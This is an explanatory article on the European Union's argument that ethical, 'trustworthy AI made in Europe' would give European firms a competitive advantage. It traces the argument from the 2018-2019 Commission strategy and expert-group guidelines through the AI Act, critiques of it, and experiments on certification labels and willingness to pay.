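# "Trustworthy AI made in Europe": the claim that ethical AI gives the EU a competitive advantage

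## What the Commission and its expert group claimed

"Trustworthy AI made in Europe" is a slogan of European Union technology policy. In 2018 and 2019 the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, and a panel of experts it had appointed argued that more people, firms and public bodies would use AI if developers built it to high ethical standards, and that this would give European companies a competitive advantage over American and Chinese ones. The argument later shaped the AI Act, the binding regulation that the EU adopted in 2024.

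Europe was behind Asia and North America in AI investment when the European Commission published its strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, in April 2018. The strategy cites McKinsey estimates that private investment in AI in 2016 was €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe, €6.5–9.7 billion in Asia and €12.1–18.6 billion in North America, which was five or six times the European figure. European firms were also slow to adopt existing technology. In 2017 only a quarter of large enterprises in the EU, and a tenth of small and medium-sized ones, used big data analytics. The Commission warned that without a greater effort, the EU risked becoming "a consumer of solutions developed elsewhere".

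The Commission's main remedy was more spending. Public and private spending on AI research in the EU was an estimated €4–5 billion a year, and the Commission wanted at least €20 billion in total from 2018 to 2020, then more than €20 billion a year for a decade. Rivals already had more money, but they lacked the EU's body of law on fundamental rights and personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, was to apply from the following month. The Commission called it a major step for building trust, and added that here the EU's "sustainable approach to technologies creates a competitive edge".

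### From "competitive edge" to "brand"

By December 2018, that single remark in a long strategy had become a formula. The European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), prepared with the member states, Norway and Switzerland, promotes "ethical, secure and cutting-edge AI made in Europe". The plan's annex, the Commission's *Coordinated Plan on the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), makes the more cautious claim that leading on ethics while fostering innovation "has the potential to become a competitive advantage for European businesses". The annex also gives a reason for rules that is unrelated to users' feelings. A predictable legal framework helps give companies the security they want for their investments.

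Eleven days later the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) for consultation. The draft describes ethics as inspiration for "a unique brand of AI". The European Commission went further in a blog post in late January 2019, *Towards a Trustworthy AI "Made in Europe"*, claiming that trustworthiness "can become a distinct European quality mark that sets us apart". A quality mark is a sign that buyers use to tell one product from another. One reader, Eberhard Schnebel, objected in a comment that the EU should open legal space for investment and let the market find out what works, as the economist Friedrich Hayek would have advised.

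The final guidelines came out on 8 April 2019, and the Commission endorsed them the same day in a Communication, a formal policy statement that all the commissioners have to agree on. The Communication, *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (European Commission, 2019), calls ethical AI a "win-win proposition". It says that respect for rights is essential in itself, makes the public readier to accept AI, and helps European AI companies "by establishing a brand of human-centric, trustworthy AI". The brand would build on European companies' existing reputation for safe, high-quality products. The Commission also announced that day that ethics was "not a luxury feature or an add-on", according to the Italian news agency AgenSIR (2019).

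The Commission's confidence in the claim varied over these twelve months. It said in April 2018 that ethics "creates" an edge, in December that ethics has "the potential to become" an advantage, and the following April that ethics increases the advantage of European companies. The Commission cited no study or market figure in any of these passages, so the changes look like a matter of drafting.

### The expert group and its two reports

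The Commission left the expert group to work out what the brand would consist of. Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission, describes its work in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The group had 52 members with ties to 28 countries and began work in June 2018, with nine months to deliver. Members came from Airbus, Bosch, SAP and Zalando, as well as Google and IBM. Others came from the consumer organisation BEUC, the digital-rights group Access Now and the European trade unions, and the academic members included philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists. The group worked by consensus, and no member used the right to attach a dissenting opinion.

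The expert group's chair, the Finnish executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä, shared the Commission's view of the economics. The IAPP's *EU high level expert group to recommend ethical use of AI* quotes him as saying, "Ethics and competitiveness are intertwined."

Trustworthy AI, in the group's final definition, has three components. It is lawful, meaning that it complies with the laws that apply to it; it is ethical, meaning that it keeps to ethical principles even where no law demands this; and it is robust, because a badly built system can do harm whatever its makers intended. The draft had only two components and put law and ethics together in one of them. Many of the more than 500 people who commented complained that this blurred the line between duties and good intentions, and the group separated the two. From the definition it derived seven requirements:

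- human agency and oversight: people can supervise the system and make their own informed choices;
- technical robustness and safety, which includes accuracy and resistance to attack;
- privacy and data governance;
- transparency: developers can trace and explain decisions, and users know that they are dealing with AI;
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness;
- societal and environmental well-being;
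- accountability, with audits, and redress for people whom the system harms.

An assessment list turns each requirement into questions for developers to answer. The guidelines were voluntary, and the group expected firms to apply them more strictly when the stakes were higher. The Commission said, for example, that a program that could recommend the wrong book needs less supervision than one that could misdiagnose cancer.

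All seven requirements concern trustworthiness, meaning whether a system deserves to be trusted, but the commercial promise depends on whether people do trust it. People may trust a bad product because it is well advertised, or ignore a sound one because they cannot see what makes it sound. In an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" on the grounds that only human beings can be trustworthy. According to Smuha, the group replied that the term covers the people and organisations around a system as well as the software. That answers Metzinger's objection, but it makes the buyer's task harder, because a buyer must now judge a whole chain of companies.

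The High-Level Expert Group on AI presented its other report, *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, on 26 June 2019. The report contains 33 recommendations to EU institutions and national governments. It treats funding as an enabler, alongside data, infrastructure, skills and regulation. It also describes public bodies as buyers of trustworthy AI. A state that insists on such systems in its own purchasing creates demand even if private customers show no interest.

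The group went well beyond voluntary ethics in its proposals on regulation. According to Smuha's summary, it asked the EU to consider compulsory traceability, audits and oversight before release for AI systems that can significantly affect people's lives. It also wanted a single European market for trustworthy AI. Agence Europe's *Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence takes a position on sensitive issues* reported that the group opposed mass surveillance, lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens. The group also warned of the risks of lacking good cloud services "respecting European norms and values". The British trade association techUK quotes this passage in *AI HLEG publishes recommendations for Trustworthy AI* and calls it too negative about cloud computing.

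### Four claims in one

The same reasoning underlies all these texts. If developers build AI to ethical and technical standards, users will learn that the systems deserve trust, and will then trust them and use them more. In the words of the High-Level Expert Group on AI, trustworthy AI "will generate user trust and, hence, facilitate AI's uptake". Wider use at home will give European producers customers and scale, and their reputation will then help them sell abroad.

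Four separate claims are packed into this chain, and each could be true or false without the others:

1. The uptake claim: people and firms use more AI when it is demonstrably trustworthy.
2. The price claim: buyers choose trustworthy AI over rival products, or pay more for it.
3. The difference claim: European AI is more trustworthy than American or Chinese AI, and buyers can tell.
4. The home-advantage claim: the gain goes to European producers, and not equally to everyone who sells in Europe.

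The Commission argued openly for the uptake claim. The price claim is mostly implicit in words such as "brand" and "quality mark", since a brand is valuable to its owner only if it affects which products people choose. The uptake claim could hold even if the thesis as a whole failed. Suppose strict rules make a hesitant hospital in Lyon willing to buy diagnostic software, and it buys from an American company that meets the rules. Uptake has risen and patients may be better off, but no European producer has gained anything.

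The difference claim also has a political version, the "third way". In discussions of European policy, the phrase refers to a model of AI distinct from that of the United States, where private capital sets the pace, and that of China, where the state does. The Commission's strategy of April 2018 already drew the contrast without the label, observing that countries had taken approaches to AI that reflected their own political, economic and social systems. A third way can mean that Europeans should govern AI by their own values regardless of market demand, or that customers elsewhere will prefer the result. The Berlin foreign-policy institute DGAP (2020) supported the first idea but had considerable doubts about the second. It urged Europe to defend its way of life "instead of following US or Chinese paths", while conceding that democracy, freedom and the rule of law are "not necessarily a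 unique selling point" in the rest of the world. It argued that a European brand of AI would need high quality standards and excellent research as well as legal compliance.

### From "made in Europe" to "for Europe"

The draft guidelines end with the aim of creating a culture of "Trustworthy AI made in Europe". Under the heading "AI For Europe", Smuha explains that this goal came to seem too narrow during the consultation, because an ethical framework should cover every AI application in Europe, wherever its makers are. The GDPR similarly binds foreign companies that handle the data of people in the EU. By June the High-Level Expert Group on AI was describing its guidelines as a step towards identifying the AI "that we want and do not want for Europe".

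The change from "made in Europe" to "for Europe" clearly makes sense as protection for citizens, because a person whom an algorithm wrongly refuses a loan is no better off if the algorithm comes from Munich. As industrial policy, however, it gives up an advantage for European producers, because it replaces something like a label of origin, which only they can earn, with something like a product standard, which lets anyone who meets it sell. The home-advantage claim then rests on the hope that European firms will find the standard easier to meet or will meet it sooner.

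American firms responded quickly. IBM, whose ethics lead Francesca Rossi sat in the expert group, announced in *Ethics as a competitive advantage in the booming artificial intelligence industry* that the guidelines reflected many of its own principles and practices. In June 2019, Microsoft declared in *Sharing the benefits of AI-driven growth* that it would join the trial of the assessment list from its first day. Such statements are easy to make, and filling in a voluntary questionnaire does not prove that a system is trustworthy. Still, they make it hard to see what would have reserved the "trustworthy AI" label for Europeans.

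The Commission did not try to reserve trustworthy AI for European companies. Its April Communication promised to explore how companies from outside the EU could take part in the trial, but it also promised "European AI companies" a competitive advantage. The Commission never explained how the two promises fit together. Small European firms had a clearer idea of what they wanted from the policy. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *AI Ethic Guidelines published* still described "Trustworthy AI made in Europe" as common branding for global markets after the guidelines had moved to the wider scope.

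### Castro's three fallacies

In August 2019, Daniel Castro called the thesis "a delusion built on three fallacies" in *Europe will be left behind if it focuses on ethics*. The fallacies were that a market exists for AI that is ethical by design, that other countries do not care about AI ethics, and that Europeans are better at producing ethical AI. He also warned that ethics could become a "smoke screen" for regulation and import barriers. Castro directed the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation in Washington, which large technology companies help to fund. Those companies had an interest in the outcome, but his arguments still need an answer.

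Castro saw virtually no evidence that consumers wanted more ethical AI, and he cited his own centre's survey, in which few Americans would pay extra for a certified smart toaster. He expected price and quality to go on deciding what people buy. The Commission had already argued that if AI is biased or simply mistaken, citizens will be reluctant "to accept or use it". That supports the claim that trust increases uptake, but Castro was disputing the claim that people will pay more for ethical AI. Someone who refuses to use AI that seems unsafe may well also refuse to pay extra for AI that seems safe.

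Castro and the Commission disagreed partly over terminology. Castro expected accuracy, safety and reliability to determine market success, while the Commission spoke of ethics, but the expert group's requirement of technical robustness and safety covers all three qualities. Under the group's definition, a diagnostic system that is fair and transparent but often wrong is not trustworthy. The thesis therefore does not neglect performance, but including accuracy somewhat weakens the difference claim, because developers everywhere try to make their systems accurate.

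As evidence that rivals also cared about ethics, Castro cited an executive order by President Trump that called for trustworthy AI systems, the Beijing AI Principles, and the principles of the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries), which the United States had signed. The Commission could hardly dispute this, since it was itself seeking common ground with Japan, Canada and Singapore. Smuha counts the spread of the expert group's ideas as a success. In May 2019, 42 countries adopted the OECD principles, and a month later the G20, whose members include China and Russia, supported principles drawn from them. The remaining defence is that the European work was more detailed. Smuha notes that the OECD principles give little detail on what following them requires in practice, whereas the expert group had written an assessment list. Metzinger, despite his misgivings, thought that the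 United States and China had "nothing comparable". This lead in detailed guidance is real, but it shrinks each time the Commission persuades another government to follow its approach.

To test the claim that Europe is better at producing ethical AI, Castro looked at the papers accepted for a 2018 conference in Stockholm on fairness, accuracy and transparency in machine learning. Americans made up 85% of the authors and Europeans 5%. The Commission based its case on European companies' reputation for safe products. Both are weak evidence. Authorship at one conference shows where academics study fairness, which doesn't establish whose products are fair, and a good reputation in cars or machinery may not carry over to software.

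Castro was less accurate about the strategy as a whole. He wrote that Europe hoped to lead in AI "simply by creating the most ethical AI systems", but the Commission had listed investment and uptake first among its three aims and ethics last. The High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote that Europe "can only broadcast its ethical approach to AI when competitive at global level". Later in the same sentence, the group called ethics the key to "responsible competitiveness". By this reasoning, Europe needs its ethics to become competitive, but has to be competitive before its ethics can spread.

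## From ethics guidelines to the AI Act

The Commission endorsed the expert group's voluntary guidelines in April 2019. By that summer Ursula von der Leyen, who was about to become its president, had promised to propose legislation on the human and ethical implications of AI within her first 100 days in office. In the meantime critics, including a member of the group, had attacked the guidelines as too soft on companies.

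### Complaints from inside the group

Thomas Metzinger had signed the guidelines, but he publicly described them as "ethics washing". Smuha explains the term as using ethical principles in place of regulation to prevent binding rules. Metzinger blamed the companies in the group. According to AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, 23 of the 52 experts came from companies, and industry members pushed to delete "red lines", meaning uses of AI that nobody should permit. Neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final version.

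Smuha's account is less critical of industry. The consensus rule kept any one faction from imposing its views, and on the most disputed points, such as whether to list human-level general AI as a concern, members often did not divide by affiliation. But a group that wants consensus tends to drop whatever a large minority rejects, and the company members were a large minority.

Metzinger's remark that only people can be trustworthy was also a practical warning that good, robust AI will make an untrustworthy company or government more effective at behaving unethically. The expert group replied that the term covers the people and organisations around a machine. If so, someone other than the owner has to do the checking, and the voluntary guidelines did not provide for that.

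In the 2021 *Forschung & Lehre* interview "Geist aus der Flasche", Metzinger called the basic European idea "goldrichtig" (spot on). He said Europe had already lost parts of the technology race to the United States and China, but ethically trustworthy technology could be the selling point that brought it forward again. He criticized large European companies, which in his view wanted ethical standards only as marketing and threatened to leave if the EU regulated them. He conceded that they had one good argument, that high standards could drive investors and researchers to countries with low ones.

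*How empty is Trustworthy AI?* (Stamboliev and Christiaens, 2024) explains how a term as vague as "trustworthy AI" could win such broad support. It calls the term an "empty signifier", the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's name for a word whose meaning stays open so that groups with different aims can unite behind it. "Sustainability", for example, appeals both to people who want green growth and to people who want the economy to shrink. Lawyers could read "trustworthy" as lawful, ethicists as ethical, and companies as robust.

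Stamboliev and Christiaens argue that industry still had the most influence in this coalition. The guidelines treat the growth of AI as a given and ethics as a way to deal with the consequences. The section on tensions covers clashes between ethical principles, but not between ethics and profit, such as the conflict between fairness and cheap CV screening when Amazon's hiring algorithm turned out to be biased against women. The assessment list is also written for managers, who would be judging their own products. Because this argument is based on the guidelines' wording, it cannot show who won which argument in the meetings. It does point to a weakness in the brand, because buyers learn very little from a term that its makers understand in different ways.

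Veale (2020), in *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations*, criticised the expert group's second report for neglecting the power and infrastructure that the digital economy depends on. This matters for the home-advantage claim because a European company can meet all seven requirements and still rent its computing from an American one. Although Access Now had a seat in the group, its *More big words on AI, but where are the actions?* called for concrete policies instead of the promotion of "so-called 'trustworthy AI'".

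### Trust as a "prerequisite"

In February 2020, the European Commission set out its plans for binding rules in a consultation document, the *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*. The *White Paper* calls trustworthiness "a prerequisite" for the uptake of AI and names lack of trust as "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI", alongside a lack of investment and skills. A year earlier, the Commission had presented ethics as a competitive advantage, which a company could choose to forgo. Because the Commission now considered trustworthiness necessary, the same reasoning about trust supported legislation.

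The Commission's remedy was an "ecosystem of trust", a set of rules that would give citizens the confidence to use AI and give companies and public bodies legal certainty. Legal certainty, which the Commission had already mentioned in 2018, does not depend on citizens' confidence. For example, clear liability rules can reassure a hospital's lawyers even if its patients are still afraid of the software.

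The Commission also became more specific about where Europe could win. It admitted that Europe was weak in consumer platforms, and expected much of the next wave of data to come from industry, business and the public sector. It reported that more than half of Europe's top manufacturers used AI in their operations, against 30% in Japan and 28% in the United States. Manufacturers employ engineers and lawyers who can examine a product before buying it, which makes them more likely to buy trustworthy AI than people downloading an app. For systems outside the high-risk category, the White Paper proposed a voluntary "quality label", the closest the Commission came to creating the quality mark it had talked about in 2019.

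Two research centres supported the plan for different reasons. GovAI's *Consultation on the European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* argued that accidents and misuse could destroy the trust that European industry needs. This is a better argument for a law than the one about branding, because one company's scandal can harm the reputation of all the others, and careful companies cannot prevent it on their own. CSER's *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI* also predicted that the rules would help European companies, but insisted that independent testing centres should do most of the checking before release, because self-assessment "cannot ensure that AI is trustworthy".

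Others objected to the Commission's priorities. The White Paper says that AI must rest on European values given its impact on society and "the need to build trust". In comments published by the Brussels research group LSTS (2022), the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt argued that Europeans should instead build trustworthy AI because they believe in certain values and rights. She pointed out that governments can also gain trust by nudging people. She wanted systems that people can test and contest, and liability for those who impose risks on others. In Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, Metzinger and his fellow expert Mark Coeckelbergh complained that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts.

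### From seven requirements to articles of law

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Its executive vice-president, Margrethe Vestager, said in a statement carried by EU Reporter that "trust is a must, not a nice to have" and that the rules would help the EU remain competitive. In the accompanying impact assessment, which analysed the policy options, the Commission listed mistrust as a problem because it would slow AI development and weaken Europe's competitiveness. The options ranged from a voluntary label to binding requirements for all AI. The Commission chose binding requirements for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for most others, and dropped the label. A voluntary label would clearly have offered weak protection, since the companies most likely to do harm could have declined it.

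*How the EU can achieve legally trustworthy AI* (Smuha et al., 2021) describes the proposed AI Act as an attempt to spell out the "lawful" component of trustworthy AI. The guidelines had named that component but set it aside to focus on the ethical and robust ones.

The EU adopted the final Act in June 2024. Under Article 1, its purpose is to improve the internal market and "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence", while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights and supporting innovation. This purpose includes uptake but not competitive advantage, although a recital (a non-binding introductory paragraph that explains the law) refers to the EU as a global leader in trustworthy AI. *Beyond trustworthy AI* observes that the Act sets no explicit goal for human trust. Recital 27 lists the seven requirements of the 2019 guidelines as "non-binding ethical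 principles", but the Act later includes binding versions of several of them.

The requirement of human agency and oversight became Article 14. Providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, overrule its output and stop it. Under the guidelines, users should also be able to make informed choices. Article 14 helps the people affected by a system's output only indirectly, through its overseers, though Article 86 lets them ask for an explanation of some decisions.

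Technical robustness and safety became Article 15, which requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must also state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use. This helps buyers compare products, but the Act does not specify how accurate a system has to be.

Societal and environmental well-being has no counterpart among the binding requirements for high-risk systems. Article 95 leaves environmental sustainability to voluntary codes of conduct. Makers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, must document the models' energy consumption, but the Act does not limit it.

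### A mark that foreign sellers can earn

The provider of a high-risk system must put it through a conformity assessment before selling it in the EU. The provider draws up technical documentation, sets up procedures for managing risk and quality, checks the system against the requirements and signs a declaration that it complies. It then attaches the CE mark. The provider does the checking itself for most of the sensitive uses that the Act lists, including hiring and credit scoring. The Act requires outside inspectors mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as many medical devices, that already needed them under other laws. It therefore omits most of the independent testing that CSER asked for.

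*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* describes the CE mark as a heuristic that spares people from judging a system's trustworthiness themselves. The mark also lets the system move freely within the EU market. But it does not show where a system comes from. The Act applies to providers wherever they are based, though those outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. A hiring program from Seattle that meets the requirements gets the same mark as one from Stuttgart. The Act also allows foreign bodies to carry out assessments if their country has an agreement with the EU.

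Every legal product in a high-risk category will carry the compulsory mark. The mark may make buyers more willing to use these products, but unlike a brand, it gives them no reason to prefer one compliant seller to another. To stand out, European producers would have to exceed the legal minimum in ways that buyers could see.

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) argue in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* that the Commission treated trustworthiness as if it meant acceptable risk. In its 2021 proposal, the Commission sought to ban systems with "unacceptable" risks and allow high-risk systems onto the market once their remaining risks were "acceptable". It said that the assessment would ensure "a high level of trustworthiness". The developer, who wants to sell the system, usually decides which risks are acceptable. The proposal gave no defined role to the people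 about whom a system makes decisions.

Laux and colleagues also doubt that the AI Act will make citizens trust AI. Studies find that trust in institutions correlates strongly with willingness to accept a risk, but it is unclear which causes the other. If trust in the regulator comes first, citizens must trust the AI Act before it can make them trust AI. If acceptance comes first, trust depends on how AI turns out in practice and on people's general attitude to it, and citizens may judge its risks differently from experts. In either case, a certificate issued before a system goes on sale cannot settle whether the system is trustworthy, because trustworthiness has to be maintained over time.

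Their analysis covers AI in public institutions and the Act as first proposed. The final version gives people affected by AI a right to complain and a right to an explanation. It also requires providers to keep monitoring systems after sale and to report serious incidents. These requirements partly address the criticism of one-off certificates, but the developer still makes most of the initial judgments about risk.

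Paul (2024), in *European artificial intelligence "trusted throughout the world"*, interprets the Act as an effort to build a market. She finds that neither rational problem-solving nor an institution's search for legitimacy fully explains the Commission's approach to risk, which she sees as the "fashioning of a competitive common AI market". The White Paper supports her reading, since the Commission warned there that separate national rules would endanger legal certainty, weaken trust and prevent "the emergence of a dynamic European industry". A single rulebook spares a Portuguese start-up from learning 27 sets of rules, but US companies such as Microsoft get the same benefit.

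### The dispute over cost

The Commission estimated in 2021 that the requirements would cost a supplier €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Eline Chivot, an analyst at Castro's think tank, the Center for Data Innovation, had already criticised the expert group's recommendations in *EU AI Recommendations Err By Doubling Down on Ethics* (2019). In July 2021 the think tank published a far higher estimate than the Commission's. In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, Chivot's colleague Benjamin Mueller calculated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%, and that a small company with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 to bring a single high-risk system to market.

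Mueller took his main assumption from a study for the Commission, in which compliance added about 17% to the cost of a system. He applied that figure to AI investment in general. Most of the €400,000 was the cost of setting up a quality management system from scratch, including the internal procedures for checking and documenting a product.

Researchers at CEPS, a Brussels think tank, who had worked on the Commission's study, replied that September in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act*. The 17% applied only to high-risk systems, which the Commission put at 5–15% of all AI applications, and only to companies that were not already doing any of the required work. Many companies test and document their products anyway, and many have a quality management system. If a tenth of AI spending goes on high-risk systems, even the full 17% adds less than 2% to the total.

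CEPS was defending its own work, but it was right about the scope of the law. Its correction is less reassuring for small companies, because a quality management system is largely a fixed cost and weighs most on a start-up with one product. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Paradoxes of the European Union's AI Regulation*, the European approach is meant to restrain large technology companies and strengthen smaller ones, and fixed costs work against that aim. The final Act simplifies some of these duties for the smallest firms, but a large American supplier can still spread the expense over many more sales than a European newcomer can. This counts against the claim that the rules give European companies a home advantage.

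### From trust to simplification

The political mood was changing by the time the Act entered into force in August 2024. A month later Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on European competitiveness that the Commission had requested. He called the ambitions of the GDPR and the AI Act commendable, but warned that their complexity and overlaps could hold back European AI developers. He described the EU's habit of adding regulatory burdens as "self-defeating" for companies in the digital sector. His warning contrasted with the Commission's position in 2019, when it counted the ethical standards that led to the Act among Europe's competitive strengths.

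The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended combining rigorous standards with "an aggressive industrial policy". It argued that Europe could credibly uphold its regulatory model only by investing in infrastructure and supporting its own AI companies. The expert group had made a similar point in 2019, when it said that the spread of Europe's ethical approach depended on Europe being competitive.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to simplify EU digital law. The part on AI came into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to start. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards companies need in order to comply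 were late. That reason is compatible with the thesis, since rules that nobody knows how to follow give companies no legal certainty. But if lack of trust is a main obstacle to the uptake of AI, the delay also slows uptake, and this received far less attention in the debate about simplification than the cost of complying.

In January 2026, while the amendments were under negotiation, the European Economic and Social Committee restated the older argument that trustworthy AI would give Europe a competitive advantage. The committee advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, trade unions and other civil society groups. It could not cite any experience with the CE mark under the Act, because the high-risk rules do not require any system to carry the mark until December 2027.

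## Experiments and surveys on trust, uptake and price

In 1970 the American economist George Akerlof showed how a market can collapse when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. His example was used cars. Buyers of AI are often in the same position. A hospital can watch a demonstration of diagnostic software but cannot easily find out how it handles rare cases or what data the developer trained it on. Akerlof's model is the best economic argument for the uptake claim, and it shows what must be true for the price claim to hold.

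### A market for lemons

In an example with invented numbers, a sound AI system is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 70 to make, while an unsound one is worth 20 and costs 30. Half the systems on offer are sound, but buyers cannot tell which. The average system is worth 60 to them, so they offer at most 60. That is less than a sound system costs to make, so the sellers of sound systems leave. Buyers then realise that only unsound systems remain and offer at most 20, which is less than those cost to make. Trade stops, even though each sale of a sound system would have created a gain of 30.

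A certificate can restart trade if only sound systems can get it and buyers trust it. Suppose a sound system costs 70 without a certificate and is worth 100 to buyers. If the certificate costs 10, the total is 80, which leaves a gain of 20 for buyer and seller to share. If it costs 35, the total is 105, more than any buyer will pay, and trade does not restart. In 2021 the Commission estimated the cost of compliance and verification at roughly 5–9% of the value of an average high-risk system. That would make the certificate cheap on average, though it could be expensive for a start-up with a single product.

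Now suppose that buyers hardly care about soundness and value a sound system at 100 and an unsound one at 95. A certificate can then raise the price by 5 at most, so one that costs 10 never pays. Sellers of sound systems can stay in the market without it, because buyers will offer 97.5 for an unknown system. Castro meant more or less this when he denied that a market for ethical AI exists.

These sums are the same wherever the seller comes from. An American company that can make a sound system for 70 and buy the same certificate for 10 gains the same amount as a European one. If many certified sellers compete, they will also bid the price down towards 80. Buyers will then keep most of the gain, and sellers may earn little extra even if the uptake claim holds.

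### Labels and the intention to use AI

Several experiments have tested whether people react to a certificate. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 Swiss adults, a sample representative by age and gender. They used a real label that a Swiss foundation had developed for digital services that pass an audit against 35 criteria, covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. Each participant chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loans) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison), and rated both from 0 to 100. After reading about the label, participants rated the same two systems again, assuming the systems had earned it.

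For high-stakes uses, average willingness to use the AI rose from 53 to 61 and trust from 49 to 58. For low-stakes uses, willingness rose from 72 to 76 and trust from 67 to 73. Willingness rose far more for the hiring program, from 36 to 64 points, than for the price comparison, from 75 to 80.

These gains are hard to interpret because the same people rated the systems before and after an explanation of the label, and no control group rated them twice without the explanation. Participants could also easily guess that their second rating was supposed to be higher.

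De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided this problem by showing the label to only some participants. Participants imagined applying for a job through MyJob, a fictional program that decides who gets an interview. In the first experiment, with 128 people recruited mostly through social media, a simple label raised the intention to use such systems by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale. In the second, with 232 people, the simple label raised it by 2.2 points, and a label listing the expert group's seven requirements raised it by 2.5.

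The third experiment had 846 participants, chosen to match the British population by age, gender and ethnicity. The detailed label raised their intention to use AI by only about half a point. This is the best estimate of the three, because the sample is the largest and the least self-selected. It may still overstate the label's effect, since the researchers told the comparison group that their system had not received a label, while in ordinary life a missing label is easy to overlook. The third experiment also included music and television recommendations, and the stakes made no significant difference to the label's effect, contrary to the Swiss result.

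The results fit the Commission's reasoning that trustworthiness leads to trust, and trust to use. Once de Almeida and colleagues controlled for trust, the label had no significant effect on intention to use the program. But they randomly assigned only the label, not trust. Participants answered the questions about trust and use in the same sitting, and someone who simply liked the program could have scored it highly on both.

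De Almeida and colleagues also found that people who had seen a labelled system trusted an unlabelled one less and were less inclined to use it. The lemons model predicts this, because buyers who know about a certificate will suspect sellers who lack it. The finding supports the price claim, since a certified seller can win customers from uncertified rivals. It gives less support to the uptake claim, because some of the extra use of labelled systems may replace use of unlabelled ones. Once the CE mark is compulsory for high-risk systems, their sellers will have no lawful uncertified rivals to win customers from.

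A graded label could still distinguish one lawful product from another. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people in Germany and Austria pictures of invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Some had a red, yellow or green label, and Pfeuffer told participants that the colour showed how well the product met the expert group's seven requirements. Trust, acceptance and the intention to use the product all rose as the rating improved.

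Products without a label got about the same ratings as those with a yellow light, which matches the assumption in the lemons model that uninformed buyers expect average quality. Makers of better products therefore lose by staying unlabelled, while makers of worse ones gain. Pfeuffer therefore recommends compulsory graded labels. With a voluntary pass-or-fail certificate, people cannot know whether a product without one failed the test or was never tested.

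The sample was small and unusual. Of the 100 participants, 71 were men and about half had a university degree. The labels also had more effect on people who rated their own knowledge of AI highly, so the general public might respond less.

General reassurance seems to have much less effect than a label on a particular product. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2023 Belgian experiment in which general information about ethical AI had little effect on citizens' trust or their support for government policy. Their privacy concerns and existing trust in government or AI were better predictors. This is a problem for the White Paper's "ecosystem of trust", which relied on citizens gaining confidence from the existence of good rules.

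The label experiments also tested a stronger certificate than the one the AI Act provides. De Almeida and colleagues told participants that a panel of experts had checked the labelled systems on behalf of a specialised foundation, whereas the Act mostly leaves the checking to providers. When Scharowski and colleagues asked who should award a label, 49% of participants named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and 5% a company. Only 55% thought that the Swiss label addressed their concerns about AI, and in separate interviews some people said it lacked a figure for how often the system is right. The Act requires accuracy figures, but they will appear in the instructions for use, which job applicants will not see.

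None of these experiments had participants choose between a European product and an American or Chinese one. The results are therefore evidence about whether people respond to signs of trustworthiness, but not about whether they associate those signs with Europe.

### What people say they would pay

The price claim depends on buyers being willing to give something up for trustworthy AI. In *Consumers Are Willing to Pay a Price for Explainable, But Not for Green AI*, König, Wurster and Siewert (2021) tested this with a choice experiment on personal AI assistants with more than 1,000 participants in Germany. In such an experiment, participants choose repeatedly between products that differ in several features, including price, and researchers infer from the choices how much each feature matters. This is a stricter test than asking people whether they care about ethics, because a participant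 who always picks the more ethical product must also accept its disadvantages.

Participants valued assistants that could explain their decisions, but minor costs cancelled out the added value. They hardly cared about energy efficiency. The expert group's seven requirements cover both features, explanations under transparency and energy efficiency under societal and environmental well-being. The result is close to the case in the lemons model where buyers value a sound system at 100 and an unsound one at 95.

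König and colleagues concluded that consumer demand would do little to bring about explainable and sustainable AI, and that regulation was necessary. This supports the AI Act but weakens the case for trustworthiness as a selling point, because companies would build trustworthy systems without being forced to if customers paid enough extra for them. The study predates ChatGPT, however, and people who now rely on an assistant for their work may value an explanation more than people did when assistants mostly set timers and played music.

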